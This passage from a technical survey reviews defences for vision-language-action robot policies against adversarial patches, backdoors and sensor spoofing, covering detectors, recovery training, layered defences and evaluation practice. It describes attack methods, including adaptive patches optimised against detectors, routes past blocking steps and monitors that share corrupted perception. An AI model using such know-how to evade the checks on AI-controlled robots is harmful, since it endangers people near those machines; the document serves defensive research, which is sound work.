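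Wang, Xu and Li also tested VPC on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, using the task of putting a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a printed UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and VPC, which detected the attack every time. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of each rate, but an improvement from 5 to 16 is very unlikely to be due to chance. They tested only one task and one attack, and gave no count of false alarms on the real arm.

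The paper calls the method lightweight but gives no timings. The alarm should add little computation, because the policy already runs the encoder. Once the alarm goes off, VPC needs 16 gradient calculations and another encoder pass for each region it blocks. A patch that stays in view would trigger this at almost every step.

### Joint readings as a guide to editing the image

RECLAIM, which Zhu and colleagues published in the same month, makes more modest use of joint readings. It searches for regions that hold the encoder's attention over time, and uses the arm's outline, projected from the joint readings, to help avoid flagging the robot as a patch. It then tries nine edits on each suspicious region, including grey filling, blurring and painting over. It keeps an edit only if that edit reduces attention to the region and an edit of a different type leaves attention to the rest of the scene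 much the same. RECLAIM is a physical defence because it passes the edited image to an unchanged model, although the model's responses guide it.

Under the UADA attack, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% for the undefended model with no patch. VPC reached a higher rate, 64.3%, from a similar clean rate, but the two groups used different patches and positions. The joint readings contributed little to RECLAIM's success, which was still 50.4% without the discount for the arm's outline. On a second model, NORA, RECLAIM raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

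Editing can also lower success when there is nothing to remove. On Long, success without a patch fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of four runs out of 20 that could be chance. But with a harmless grey or scrambled patch in view, success fell by 25 points over 60 runs each, so the harm is probably real. VPC didn't lower success on clean Long tasks, though its task results don't include a harmless patch.

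### Attackers who know about the check

Wang, Xu and Li tried two adaptive attacks, both variants of UADA against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. In effect, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ \mathbb E\,\lVert a-a^{\text{adv}}\rVert^2-\lambda\,C(\delta)$$

where $a$ is the correct action, $a^{\text{adv}}$ is the action with patch $\delta$ in view, and $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will give up to avoid detection. In the first variant, $C$ is the change in the features of the regions containing the robot. In the second, it is $D_{PV}$ itself, so the attacker optimises directly against the detector.

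Both variants showed the same trade-off. With a small $\lambda$, the patch still made the robot fail, but it disturbed the robot's features or set off the detector. With a large $\lambda$, it avoided both effects but did little more damage than random noise. The first variant left the attacker free to disturb the model's view of the bowl that the robot had to move, but the search found no effective way to do so. UADA therefore apparently depends heavily on disrupting the robot's features.

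A better attack could still exist, because a search that starts from UADA may miss patches of another kind. Neither variant tries to defeat the blocking step. An attacker could, for example, use several patches to exhaust the limit on blocked regions.

### When the arm looks right and the robot still fails

VPC checks only the position of the arm. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that an attack on object perception could escape detection by leaving the robot's features intact. They expect such attacks to require detailed knowledge of the task and therefore to transfer poorly.

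The patch of Liu and colleagues, published in the same month, is evidence against that expectation. The attacker chooses which object to disrupt by placing the patch beneath it, without optimising the patch again. Liu and colleagues put it under the second object in six tasks that involved moving two objects. Average success across five policies was about 3%, but in 87% to 90% of the failed runs the robot had already handled the first object correctly. A policy that could no longer locate its own arm could hardly have done that. The patch might still corrupt the robot's features once the gripper gets close, and VPC could then raise a late alarm, but nobody has tested VPC against this attack.

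Some backdoors would also pass the check. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the arm's real starting pose, so the joint readings are accurate and agree with the camera. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across five VLA models.

The joint readings have to be trustworthy. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors. Joint sensors are harder to reach from outside because they are inside the arm, but an attacker who has broken into the robot's controller could report false angles, and VPC would then look for the arm in the wrong place.

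Calibration matters for the same reason. If someone knocks the camera, the predicted position of the arm shifts even though nothing is wrong with the scene. VPC can detect this, with an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.88 for a three-degree change of view and about 0.95 for five degrees. Wang, Xu and Li present this as an extra use of the method, which could be valuable. But the alarm doesn't distinguish a knocked camera from a patch, so VPC might start blocking harmless parts of the image. Its projection also assumes a camera fixed relative to the robot's base. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the gripper stays in nearly the same place in the image and the comparison would probably reveal less.

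### Comparing cameras with depth, lidar and radar

Other sensors can check parts of the scene beyond the arm, but feeding their data into the same network as the camera images may not help. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five networks that combine a camera with radar. Strong vertical blur on the camera images alone cut one detector's mean average precision from 0.473 to 0.354 and made another network's depth error five times as large, although the radar data were intact. The networks relied mainly on the camera. Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit checks for disagreement between sensors. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, make such a check by comparing a vehicle's motion as estimated from lidar with its motion according to inertial sensors, which a laser aimed at the lidar can't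 affect. The check detected false lidar data with over 90% accuracy, and the vehicle then navigated by the inertial estimate until the attack ended.

An attacker who can deceive both sensors in matching ways defeats this kind of check. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a 3D-printed object from 2021 that fooled camera and lidar together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera and lidar data of 400 driving scenes, and the detector accepted 342 of them. The study edited recorded data and did not build the attack equipment. Its detector, PointPillars, was designed for lidar, so the false lidar points may account for most of this result. For robot grasping, *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses patches to make robots safer around people. It found that colour-only patches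 work less well on a model that also uses depth, and that optimising colour and depth together overcomes this.

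## Recovery after the patch is removed

A defence that blocks a patch gives the policy a clean view again, but it doesn't put the arm or the objects back where they were. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026), Wu and colleagues tested whether a robot can still finish its task from the resulting positions. In simulation, they briefly exposed OpenVLA-OFT to an EDPA patch, which disrupts the visual encoder's features, then removed the patch and let the same policy continue.

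With the patch in view for the whole run, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal, the two suites tested. These figures combine the patch's direct effect on each new action with the consequences of earlier wrong actions. After the patch is removed, only those consequences remain, and they must lie in the physical state of the scene because OpenVLA-OFT keeps no memory of earlier images.

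Two studies from June 2026 looked at what happens after a disturbance ends. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps and then released it. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the policy finished the task afterwards. *ARB4WM* (2026) describes attacks on either the first or second half of an episode, against agents that carry a memory from frame to frame. First-half attacks generally lowered the score more. That may be because the corrupted memory outlasts the attack, but the score also adds up over the whole episode, so an early mistake has longer to lower it. Neither study shows whether an optimised attack does more lasting damage than any other disturbance of the same size and length.

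### Returning to the same moment

Wu and colleagues define recovery as the chance of success from a given state with no patch present:

$$Q_\pi(s,H)=\Pr(\text{success within } H \text{ steps}\mid s,\ \pi,\ \text{no patch})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the simulated scene, $\pi$ is the policy, and $H$ is the number of steps left. The simulator and the policy are deterministic, so $Q_\pi$ is 0 or 1 for each run, and the recovery rate is the share of runs where $Q_\pi = 1$.

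To measure recovery, Wu and colleagues have to stop a run, save it and resume it exactly. LIBERO's standard snapshot doesn't allow this because it leaves out the gripper's internal command, the camera and joint data from the moment of saving, and some variables that determine where fixtures stand and how they look. Without the gripper command, the first action after resuming can shift by 0.148 on the policy's normalised scale. Without the fixture variables, a pixel value can be off by as much as 198 out of 255. They save all of this data and accept a saved state only if the resumed run repeats the original actions and ends at the same step with the same result. Other studies that resume LIBERO runs from ordinary snapshots may contain similar errors.

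A patch can be in view for some time before it has much influence, so they start counting at the attack's onset, $t^*$. The onset is the first of two consecutive action chunks in which the patch changes the policy's action more than a random pattern does in 95% of cases. Each eight-step chunk takes 0.4 seconds, so five chunks last two seconds.

### Controls for clutter, error size and direction

A robot might recover poorly after an attack simply because something blocked its view, or because any large error would have sent it off course. Wu and colleagues therefore reran each episode with other disturbances and resumed all versions at the same point, with the same number of steps left.

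One control replaces the EDPA patch with a random pattern of the same size in the same place. Two others use no patch and add an error directly to the policy's actions:

$$\eta_t=\rho_t\,\frac{u}{m(u)}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the average size of the error that the EDPA patch caused at chunk $t$ of the same episode, $u$ is a random direction, and $m(u)$ is the average absolute value of its components. In one version $u$ changes at every chunk, and in the other it stays fixed for the whole episode, in case a steady push is harder to undo than a series of random ones.

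The table gives recovery rates in percent. Runs with no disturbance always succeeded.

| Suite and chunks after onset | EDPA patch | Error, changing direction | Error, fixed direction | Random pattern | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 0 | 77.9 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 77 |
| Long, 1 | 70.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 75 |
| Long, 2 | 64.9 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 74 |
| Long, 5 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 69 |
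| Goal, 0 | 96.8 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Goal, 1 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 92 |
| Goal, 2 | 75.0 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 92 |
| Goal, 5 | 39.3 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 89 |

After two seconds of attack on Long, the robot recovered in 25 of 69 episodes, compared with 62 after errors of the same size in changing directions and 60 after errors of the same size in a fixed direction. The gap between the attack and the fixed-direction control is 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). The gap appears in all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, so a few unusual tasks can't explain it.

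The robot normally fails 9% of Long runs, so its perfect score without a disturbance suggests that the comparison includes only episodes it finishes when undisturbed. That is a sensible choice, but it makes these rates somewhat higher than ordinary success rates would be.

The original OpenVLA, which produces one action at a time, recovered even less often. On Long, when the patch was removed five chunks' worth of time after onset, it finished one of 33 episodes with the EDPA patch and 14 of 33 with the random pattern. This test had no action-error controls. Both models also share the same backbone, so it's still unclear whether unrelated policies behave the same way.

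### Why the robot doesn't get back on course

No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that the robot mostly lost the ability to finish in the time left, and that the scene had not changed irreversibly. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a run that neither succeeds nor crashes the simulator can only end by running out of steps, and a bottle lying on its side is still in the workspace. Giving the failed runs more steps would show whether the robot could still finish the task.

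Contact with the scene is a better clue to why recovery fell. On Long, the arm touched something for an average of 8.9 steps under the EDPA patch, compared with 3.9 under the random pattern and 0.5 with no disturbance, so it may well have moved objects. On Goal, it hardly touched anything, yet recovery still fell to 39.3%. An awkward arm position therefore seems enough to make the policy fail, which fits the general weakness of policies that learn by copying demonstrations.

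OpenVLA-OFT also recovers poorly from its own mistakes. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 2,000 situations in which robot policies had failed without any attack, for example by dropping or displacing an object. OpenVLA-OFT finished the task from 20.8% of these situations, averaged over four groups of tasks, although it succeeds in about 97% of ordinary runs. Policies recovered more often with shorter action chunks, because they could respond sooner to the mistake.

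None of this explains why the EDPA patch does more lasting damage than an equally large random error. The steady direction of the patch's errors is not enough to explain it, because the fixed-direction errors are even steadier and do far less harm. On Long, consecutive errors have an average similarity of 0.81 with the patch and 0.37 with the random pattern, where 1 means the same direction.

However, the controls match only the average size of the error. An error that falls entirely on the gripper's height counts the same as one spread over position, rotation and grip, though it could be much more harmful. The simulator also limits the size of each action after the control error is added, so some control errors may have been smaller than intended. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

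They also tested only EDPA, with the patch pasted digitally at a fixed place in both cameras' images. A printed patch on the table would move across the wrist camera's view as the arm moved, so the errors it caused might be less steady and the lasting damage smaller.

### The recovery adapter

To test whether training can help, Wu and colleagues built a recovery adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the layers of OpenVLA-OFT's backbone. The original weights stay frozen. They collected states from one, two and five chunks after the onset of an attack, and kept those from which the original policy succeeds without the patch but fails with it. About half of the states qualified. Training then minimises

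$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s}\,\big\lVert \pi_\theta(R(s)\oplus\delta)-\pi_0(R(s))\big\rVert_1+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $R(s)$ is the clean image of state $s$, $\delta$ is the patch, $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with the adapter. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves ordinary performance by including clean demonstrations.

In the tests, the adapter switched on at a fixed time after the attack began, and the patch stayed in view until the end. None of the patches had been used in training. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs for each method.

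| Training | Long, on after 1 chunk | Long, on after 5 | Goal, on after 1 chunk | Goal, on after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Ordinary image augmentation | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Offline adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7 | 21.8 | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| Recovery adapter, shortest delay only | 41.0 | 21.8 | 84.5 | 40.5 |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |

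The adapter helps a lot if it switches on early, but the recovery data apparently contribute nothing. Offline adversarial fine-tuning does about as well, though it only pastes patches onto ordinary demonstration images and includes no states that an attack has disturbed. If training on disturbed states taught the policy to recover from them, the adapter should have an advantage after five chunks, when the arm is furthest off course. Instead, it does worst of the three adversarially trained versions at that point. The differences are only one or two episodes in runs of 26 on Long and 28 on Goal, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that their adapter is better.

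The formula suggests this is because the adapter is trained to match what the original policy would do with a clean view, so it learns to act as if the patch weren't there. It gets no examples of recovering better than the original policy does. At best, switching it on should therefore work about as well as removing the patch.

Wu and colleagues say they tested the adapter only on states from which the original policy can recover, but it's unclear at what point they applied this condition. Twenty-six of the 30 Long episodes qualified, yet in the main experiment only about a third were still recoverable five chunks after the onset. Some of the late starts may therefore have been unrecoverable, which could partly explain the 20.5%.

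With the adapter on, clean success stayed at 93.3% on Long and rose slightly on Goal, though each figure comes from only 30 episodes per training run. An operator could therefore leave the adapter on all the time and avoid the delay. The experiment didn't include this setup, although it would be the natural way to use adversarial fine-tuning.

Training that does include recovery has had modest results so far. Jo and colleagues trained a module that corrects a frozen policy's movements while a joint is faulty. When the arm strays too far from the path it would have taken without the fault, the training target directs it back. With one joint locked, average success rose from 42.3% to 46.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 48.4% to 55.2% for π0.5. Liu and colleagues recorded people steering the robot out of failures and added over 3,000 of these recordings to the training data. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery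 rate rose only from 20.8% to 25.4%, and its ordinary success rate fell slightly. Giving the policy an image of the initial scene raised recovery slightly more, to 26.8%. Neither group tested its method against patches.

### A late alarm can waste a good detector

For a hybrid defence, these results mean that the detector's accuracy and its speed have to be judged together with the policy's ability to recover. If an alarm comes after $k$ chunks with probability $p_k$, and the robot recovers from that point at rate $R(k)$, then overall

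$$\text{success}\approx\sum_k p_k R(k)+\Big(1-\sum_k p_k\Big)R_{\text{missed}}$$

where $R_{\text{missed}}$ is the success rate when the alarm never sounds. Suppose a defence removes the patch perfectly as soon as it detects it. With the figures for Long, a detector that catches 98% of attacks after five chunks gives about 36% success. A detector that catches only 80%, but after one chunk, gives about 58%. This is a rough calculation, since the rates come from slightly different sets of episodes, but a comparison of detection rates alone would favour the wrong detector.

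The delay is measured from the onset, so a detector that recognises the patch itself may find it before then. On Long, the median onset was at step 58, six chunks after the first point at which Wu and colleagues checked for it. On Goal, the median onset was at that first point, which leaves almost no time for early detection. The joint-sensor check in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* examines every time step and can respond quickly, whereas the patch search of Zhu and colleagues runs in full only every 20 steps, or two and a half chunks.

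Engineers who work on vehicles and other machines with conventional controllers met this problem earlier. In *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Akowuah and Kong set a detection deadline, the time by which a system must detect an attack to avoid harm. Their detector becomes more sensitive as the deadline approaches, which also produces more false alarms. Lu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) that the alarm also doesn't show when the attack began. A controller that relies on past sensor data needs the start time, or it may plan its recovery from false readings.

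In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues calculated at each step whether the system could still return to safety. In a test with a small four-wheeled vehicle, a conventional detector raised its alarm while the vehicle was still on the track, but too late to prevent a collision. Their detector raised its alarm earlier, and the vehicle recovered. In simulation, it always left enough time to recover, while the conventional detectors failed to guarantee this in 37% to 95% of attacks, depending on the test. Their detector raised more false alarms than both conventional detectors in only two of nine tests.

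Calculating the deadline requires a linear model of how the vehicle moves and a definition of which states are safe. Neither is readily available for a VLA-controlled robot arm that handles loose objects. A developer would have to estimate the deadline for each task experimentally, interrupting attacks at different times and counting how often the robot still finishes.

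## How physical and model-based parts are combined

The defences described so far combine their parts in four ways. The parts can work in sequence, the model can control the physical part, a separate sensor can check the model's perception, or a detector can switch the robot to a backup behaviour. The arrangement determines what the robot does when one part makes an error and how many parts an attacker has to defeat.

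### Four arrangements

When the two parts run in sequence, the physical part cleans or masks the image and a hardened model works on the result. The clearest tested example is CertVLA with the OpenVLA model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on masked images, though they ran no control to separate the two parts' contributions. The physical part also has to remove at least some of the attack. JPEG compression and blurring barely changed OpenVLA's failure rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, so putting either in front of a hardened model would probably add little.

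Hardened models may be getting easier to produce. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train encoders against attacks on several source tasks, then add the combined weight change to the encoder of a model fine-tuned for a different task. They keep the direction of the average change but set its size from the source changes, because simple averaging would shrink it. Two equally large changes at right angles, for example, average to 71% of their original size. On a PiPER arm facing printed patches, the method raised success from 20.3% to 45.8%. It adds no computation at run time, so an operator could place the hardened model behind any image cleaner. There seems to be no published test of that pairing on a VLA model. Researchers tend to present the two methods as rivals. The paper on SARF, the attention-based encoder retraining, lists added delay as a drawback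 of image cleaning, while Zhu and colleagues list the need for retraining as a drawback of encoder hardening.

In a loop, the attacked model helps to direct the defence, because its output determines its next input. Rein-EAD uses its current belief to choose the next camera position. RECLAIM forms a smaller loop within one frame, where the policy's attention determines which edit, if any, RECLAIM keeps.

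A cross-check compares the model's perception with evidence from another source, as VPC does with the joint sensors. A fallback runs the ordinary policy until an alarm, then switches to a recovery policy or slows or stops the machine. Wu and colleagues tested the recovery step by switching on their recovery adapter at fixed times, and left combining detection with recovery to future work.

| Arrangement | Changes | Trusts | Cost at run time | Leaves open | Tested? |
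|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained encoder alone, for comparison | Weights | Similarity of training patches to real ones | None | Unfamiliar attacks | Simulation and real arm |
| Sequence: CertVLA with masked training | Image and weights | The stated limit on patch size | Up to 90 model calls per decision with nine masks | Larger or separate patches; hidden targets | Simulation, without a control |
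| Sequence: image cleaner, then hardened encoder | Image and weights | The cleaner's choice of region | The cleaner's time | How the encoder handles cleaned images | No |
| Loop: Rein-EAD | Camera position and network | Weakening of the pattern at other angles | Up to 16 camera moves | Patterns made for many views; unsafe movements | Simulated recognition tasks only |
| Loop: RECLAIM | Image | The attacked model's attention | 549 ms per step on average, against 265 ms undefended | Patches that don't hold attention | Simulation |
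| Cross-check: VPC | Attention in the encoder | Joint sensors and camera calibration | Little before an alarm, many encoder passes after it | Attacks that leave the arm's appearance intact | Simulation and real arm |
| Fallback: detector, then recovery adapter | Weights in use | A prompt alarm | The detector's time | Harm done before the alarm | Adapter only, in simulation |
| Fallback: independent monitor, then slow, stop or ask for help | Actions | The monitor's own sensors | Depends on the monitor | Where and how to stop | Proposed in surveys |

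### When a second layer helps

Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of attacks get past both, because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If every attack that passes the second layer also passes the first, 10% get through, and the first layer adds nothing. Writing $M_1$ and $M_2$ for a miss by each layer,

$$P(M_1\cap M_2)=P(M_2)\,P(M_1\mid M_2)$$

The last factor is the first layer's miss rate on attacks that get past the second layer. None of the robot studies described here measures this rate.

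He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether images made to fool one detector for image classifiers would also fool others. They took three detectors that different groups had designed separately, made images to fool each one, and tried those images on the other two. Depending on the pair and the direction, 18% to 96% of the images also fooled the other detector. Images made against the first detector fooled the third 96% of the time, so an attacker who beats the first needs almost no extra work to get past the third. Images made against the third fooled the first only 21% of the time.

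An attack on all three detectors together still worked. It needed only 60% more distortion than an attack on the undefended classifier, which was still too little for a person to notice. Attacks also beat defences designed to complement each other, such as one that reduces the number of colours and another that smooths the image. On small colour photographs, the attack on this pair needed less distortion than the attack on colour reduction alone. An image that beats the pair should also beat colour reduction, so the search against the single defence had probably missed images that needed less distortion. Distortion is also a poor guide to how well a defence protects a robot, because a patch can use any colours within its area.

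Even when the layers are independent, the 2% figure can understate the risk because it describes a randomly chosen attack, while attackers can test several and use one that works. If each candidate patch has an independent 2% chance of passing both layers, an attacker who can test 50 candidates on a copy of the system has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes.

*ATHENA* (2020) gives more support to combining weak defences, as long as there are many of them and they differ. It trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combines their answers, but it reports that sets of two or three transformations rarely work against every kind of attacker. This is a problem for robots, because their defences usually have only two or three parts and running extra copies of the model takes a lot of computation. Ten copies of OpenVLA running one after another would take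 about 2.7 seconds per decision.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested a common rule of thumb that two defences won't undermine each other if they act at different stages, such as during training and during use. On 30 previously untested combinations, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 36%, where guessing would get 50%. The paper's own rule, which is based on whether a later defence removes something an earlier one relies on or overwrites its changes, reached 86%. For example, some owners mark a model by training it to respond to a secret pattern, and adversarial training can then suppress that response. The defences targeted different risks in classifiers, so the results don't show whether two layers stop more patches than one. But they are a reason not to assume that a physical part and a model-based part will work together just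 because they act in different places.

Layers add the most when defeating one makes the other harder to defeat. The best example so far is the adaptive attacks on VPC, in which patches that evaded the joint-sensor check did little more damage than random noise. A second camera adds limited protection. Comparing the two views could reveal a laser aimed at one lens, but not a printed patch, such as a sticker on the table or the patch Liu and colleagues designed for two cameras at once. A printed patch is a real object, so the views will match if neither camera has been tampered with.

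### Alarms over a whole run

A detector that gives a false alarm on 1% of clean frames sounds accurate, but a robot processes hundreds of frames in a task. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 frames is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{200}\approx 0.87$$

Adding a second detector makes false alarms more likely if either detector can raise the alarm alone. With two independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over the same period rises to 98%. Extra layers therefore reduce missed attacks but cause more interruptions.

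Requiring several alarms in a row helps a lot if false alarms are scattered. In practice they probably come in clusters, since a shadow that confuses the detector in one frame will usually still be there in the next. The second column below shows the case where half of all false alarms are followed by another in the next frame, with the same overall rate of 1%.

| Alarms in a row required | Independent frames | Clustered alarms |
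|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 64% |
| 2 | 2% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 22% |

With this much clustering, even a rule of three gives a false alarm in more than a fifth of clean runs. The published figures don't show how clustered real alarms are. The main detection test in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* used seven frames from each of 40 runs per suite, which is enough to estimate a rate per frame but not how alarms accumulate over a run.

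Waiting for confirmation also delays the response to an attack. If the robot checks every step at 20 steps per second, each extra alarm adds only 0.05 seconds. If it checks once per action chunk, each adds 0.4 seconds. On the long tasks of Wu and colleagues, a delay of two chunks after the attack's onset lowered recovery by 13 points, so requiring three alarms in a row could lower it by that much even with a detector that never misses. A weaker detector that catches 60% of attacked frames, independently, needs on average 1.7 checks for a single alarm, 4.4 for two in a row and 9.1 for three.

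CertVLA avoids part of this problem by setting its threshold on whole runs, so its rejection rate stays within the permitted limit however strongly the frames are related. VPC could do the same by recording the highest inconsistency in each clean run and choosing a threshold that only 5% of runs exceed. If each run had 200 independent frames, this threshold would cause a false alarm on about one frame in 3,900. The higher threshold would miss more attacks, but the operator would know how often false alarms would interrupt the robot's work.

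False alarms matter more when the response to them is disruptive. VPC's false-alarm rate of 1.7% per frame on OpenVLA would produce at least one false alarm in about 98% of 220-step runs if frames were independent. That is tolerable if the robot only blocks a few image regions for one step, but not if it stops the arm each time. A sensible design would start with a mild response and use disruptive ones only if the alarm persists.

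### Parts that get in each other's way

Cleaning an image can make it unlike anything in the policy's training data. Lu and colleagues found that, with the number of masks fixed at 64, larger masks lowered both ordinary and certified success, more so for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. RECLAIM's edits also lowered success when the patch in view was harmless. Training the policy on masked or edited images could reduce this problem, but it ties the model to one cleaner. An encoder hardened on images that still contain patches may not have learned to handle a grey rectangle or a painted-over tabletop.

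Hardening can also remove the signal that a detector needs. RECLAIM looks for regions that hold the policy's attention, and SARF trains the encoder so that patches no longer attract it. RECLAIM has nothing left to clean if SARF works fully, but if SARF works only partly, a patch might still push the actions off course without drawing enough attention for RECLAIM to find it. VPC has a milder problem, because retraining the encoder changes its features and the developer would have to measure the robot and background averages again. These conflicts are untested predictions based on how the methods work, but they fit the first kind of conflict that Duddu and colleagues describe.

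Their second kind, overwriting, could happen when a customer fine-tunes a hardened model. The new training is not designed to preserve resistance to patches, so it may undo some of the protection. Zhang and colleagues use the reverse order, adding their change after the model has learned its task.

### A monitor with its own evidence

A safety monitor may fail together with the policy it supervises if both rely on the same corrupted estimate of the surroundings. Liu and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey of world-model security, give the example of a mobile robot that encounters a sticker near a glass door. The robot's safety monitor is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, and it checks each proposed movement. The sticker corrupts the robot's estimate of its surroundings, so the policy proposes driving forwards and the world model predicts three seconds without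 an obstacle. The monitor therefore approves a movement that would cause a collision, even though its predictions follow correctly from the false estimate.

The survey concludes that backup checks must be independent of the safety model, or they may share its corrupted state, errors about physics or misplaced confidence. Li and colleagues note more broadly that weaknesses in perception carry through to planning and action, so a check late in the chain can inherit them. Adding a second network is not enough if it uses the same camera image as the first.

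The cases suggest that a defence needs independent evidence, and that a separate network is neither necessary nor sufficient to provide it. VPC uses the policy's own corrupted features, but it checks them against joint angles that a patch can't change. CertVLA uses the same policy for every prediction, but its masks guarantee that at least one prediction in each comparison is unaffected by the patch. RECLAIM has less protection of this kind because both measurements it uses to rank edits come from the attacked model. The main one is how much an edit reduces attention to a region, and the other is how certain it makes the policy's next action. A patch that makes the policy confidently wrong could therefore distort the ranking.

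Independent evidence also has limits. A monitor that relies on force sensors might detect the door, but only after the arm has hit it. Lidar would measure distance without the camera, but glass can be hard for it to detect. Each extra sensor also needs calibration and adds false alarms.

### Stopping with a cup in the gripper

Surveys often recommend that a robot stop, slow down, replan, gather more sensor data or ask a person for help when risk is high. Liu and colleagues list all five responses. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that current agents often keep going instead, because their perception, planning and control modules rarely pass on their uncertainty. An alarm raised in the encoder therefore helps only if it reaches the controller.

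The five responses to a suspected camera attack have different requirements and risks. The robot can rely on its joint sensors to slow down or hold still. Replanning from the same image may only produce another bad plan, and moving the camera for a better look could cause a collision. Handing over to a person takes time, and the survey warns that people may trust the system too much.

Even holding still can be unsafe. An arm that freezes while carrying a cup may leave it tilted or above someone's hand. Cutting the power could drop the cup, and opening the gripper certainly would. Ma and colleagues argue that actions which are safe individually can combine to produce an unsafe result. A correct pouring movement followed by a correct emergency stop is one example. The right response depends on what the robot is holding, and Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper doesn't prove a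 secure grasp. A robot that no longer relies on its cameras would need touch or force sensors to check its grasp.

Restarting is also hard. The policy was probably trained on few demonstrations that start with the arm stopped halfway through a task, and someone may have moved the bowl in the meantime. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so developers need to provide for recovery, safe termination or human assistance. For a robot arm, safe termination might mean slowly lowering the cup until it touches a surface and then releasing it, which requires knowing in advance that the space below is clear.

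In CertVLA, the robot carries on when the checks fail, but the results give a rough estimate of the effect of stopping. Stopping for good at the first uncertified decision would have lowered π0's success rate by about 22 percentage points in the simulated patch tests and cut π0.5's successes on the real arm from six to three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the uncertified runs ended in a collision or a spill, which Lu and colleagues don't report. An operator who wanted to stop on failed checks would also have to loosen the guarantee, because the calibration in these tests allows up to half of clean runs to fail.

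## How to test a defence, and what current tests leave unknown

A convincing test of a defence has four steps:

1. The developers state the attacker's limits: how large the patch may be, where it may go, what the attacker knows, and how much computing and how many attempts the attacker may use.
2. Someone, preferably from another group, makes a new attack against the finished defence with all its parts switched on.
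3. The robot carries out whole tasks with the attack in view, with a harmless object of the same size, and with neither.
4. The team repeats all this on a real robot.

No robot study described so far has completed all four. SARF, the encoder retraining that also corrects the model's attention, comes close in simulation, where its developers made a new patch to attack the finished model and used a noise patch as a control. On the real arm, they tested it only with the same printed patch as the other models.

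The new attack takes too little computing time to justify skipping it. Watanabe and colleagues ran 300 trials to find each spotlight, which took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card. Training each simulated SmolVLA policy took about 114 hours on the same type of card. Repeating the search against the colour-augmented policy would have added at most an eighth to that time, and would have shown whether the policy resists a light chosen specifically for it.

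### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Most attacks on neural networks follow gradients. They calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, move the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. A defence can break this procedure without making the model any safer. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't progress. A damaging patch may still exist, because larger changes would push pixels to the next level. Random edits, all-or-nothing choices and very long chains of calculation can also hide gradients.

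In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of nine recent defences for image classifiers. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, often by replacing the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 newer defences. Their developers had already tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked, but better-designed attacks got past all 13.

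The 2018 paper also lists signs that a test is flawed. One is that an attacker who has the weights does worse than one who doesn't. Another is that an attack with no size limit sometimes fails. Some pattern covering the entire image must make a robot fail, so if the search can't find one, it isn't working.

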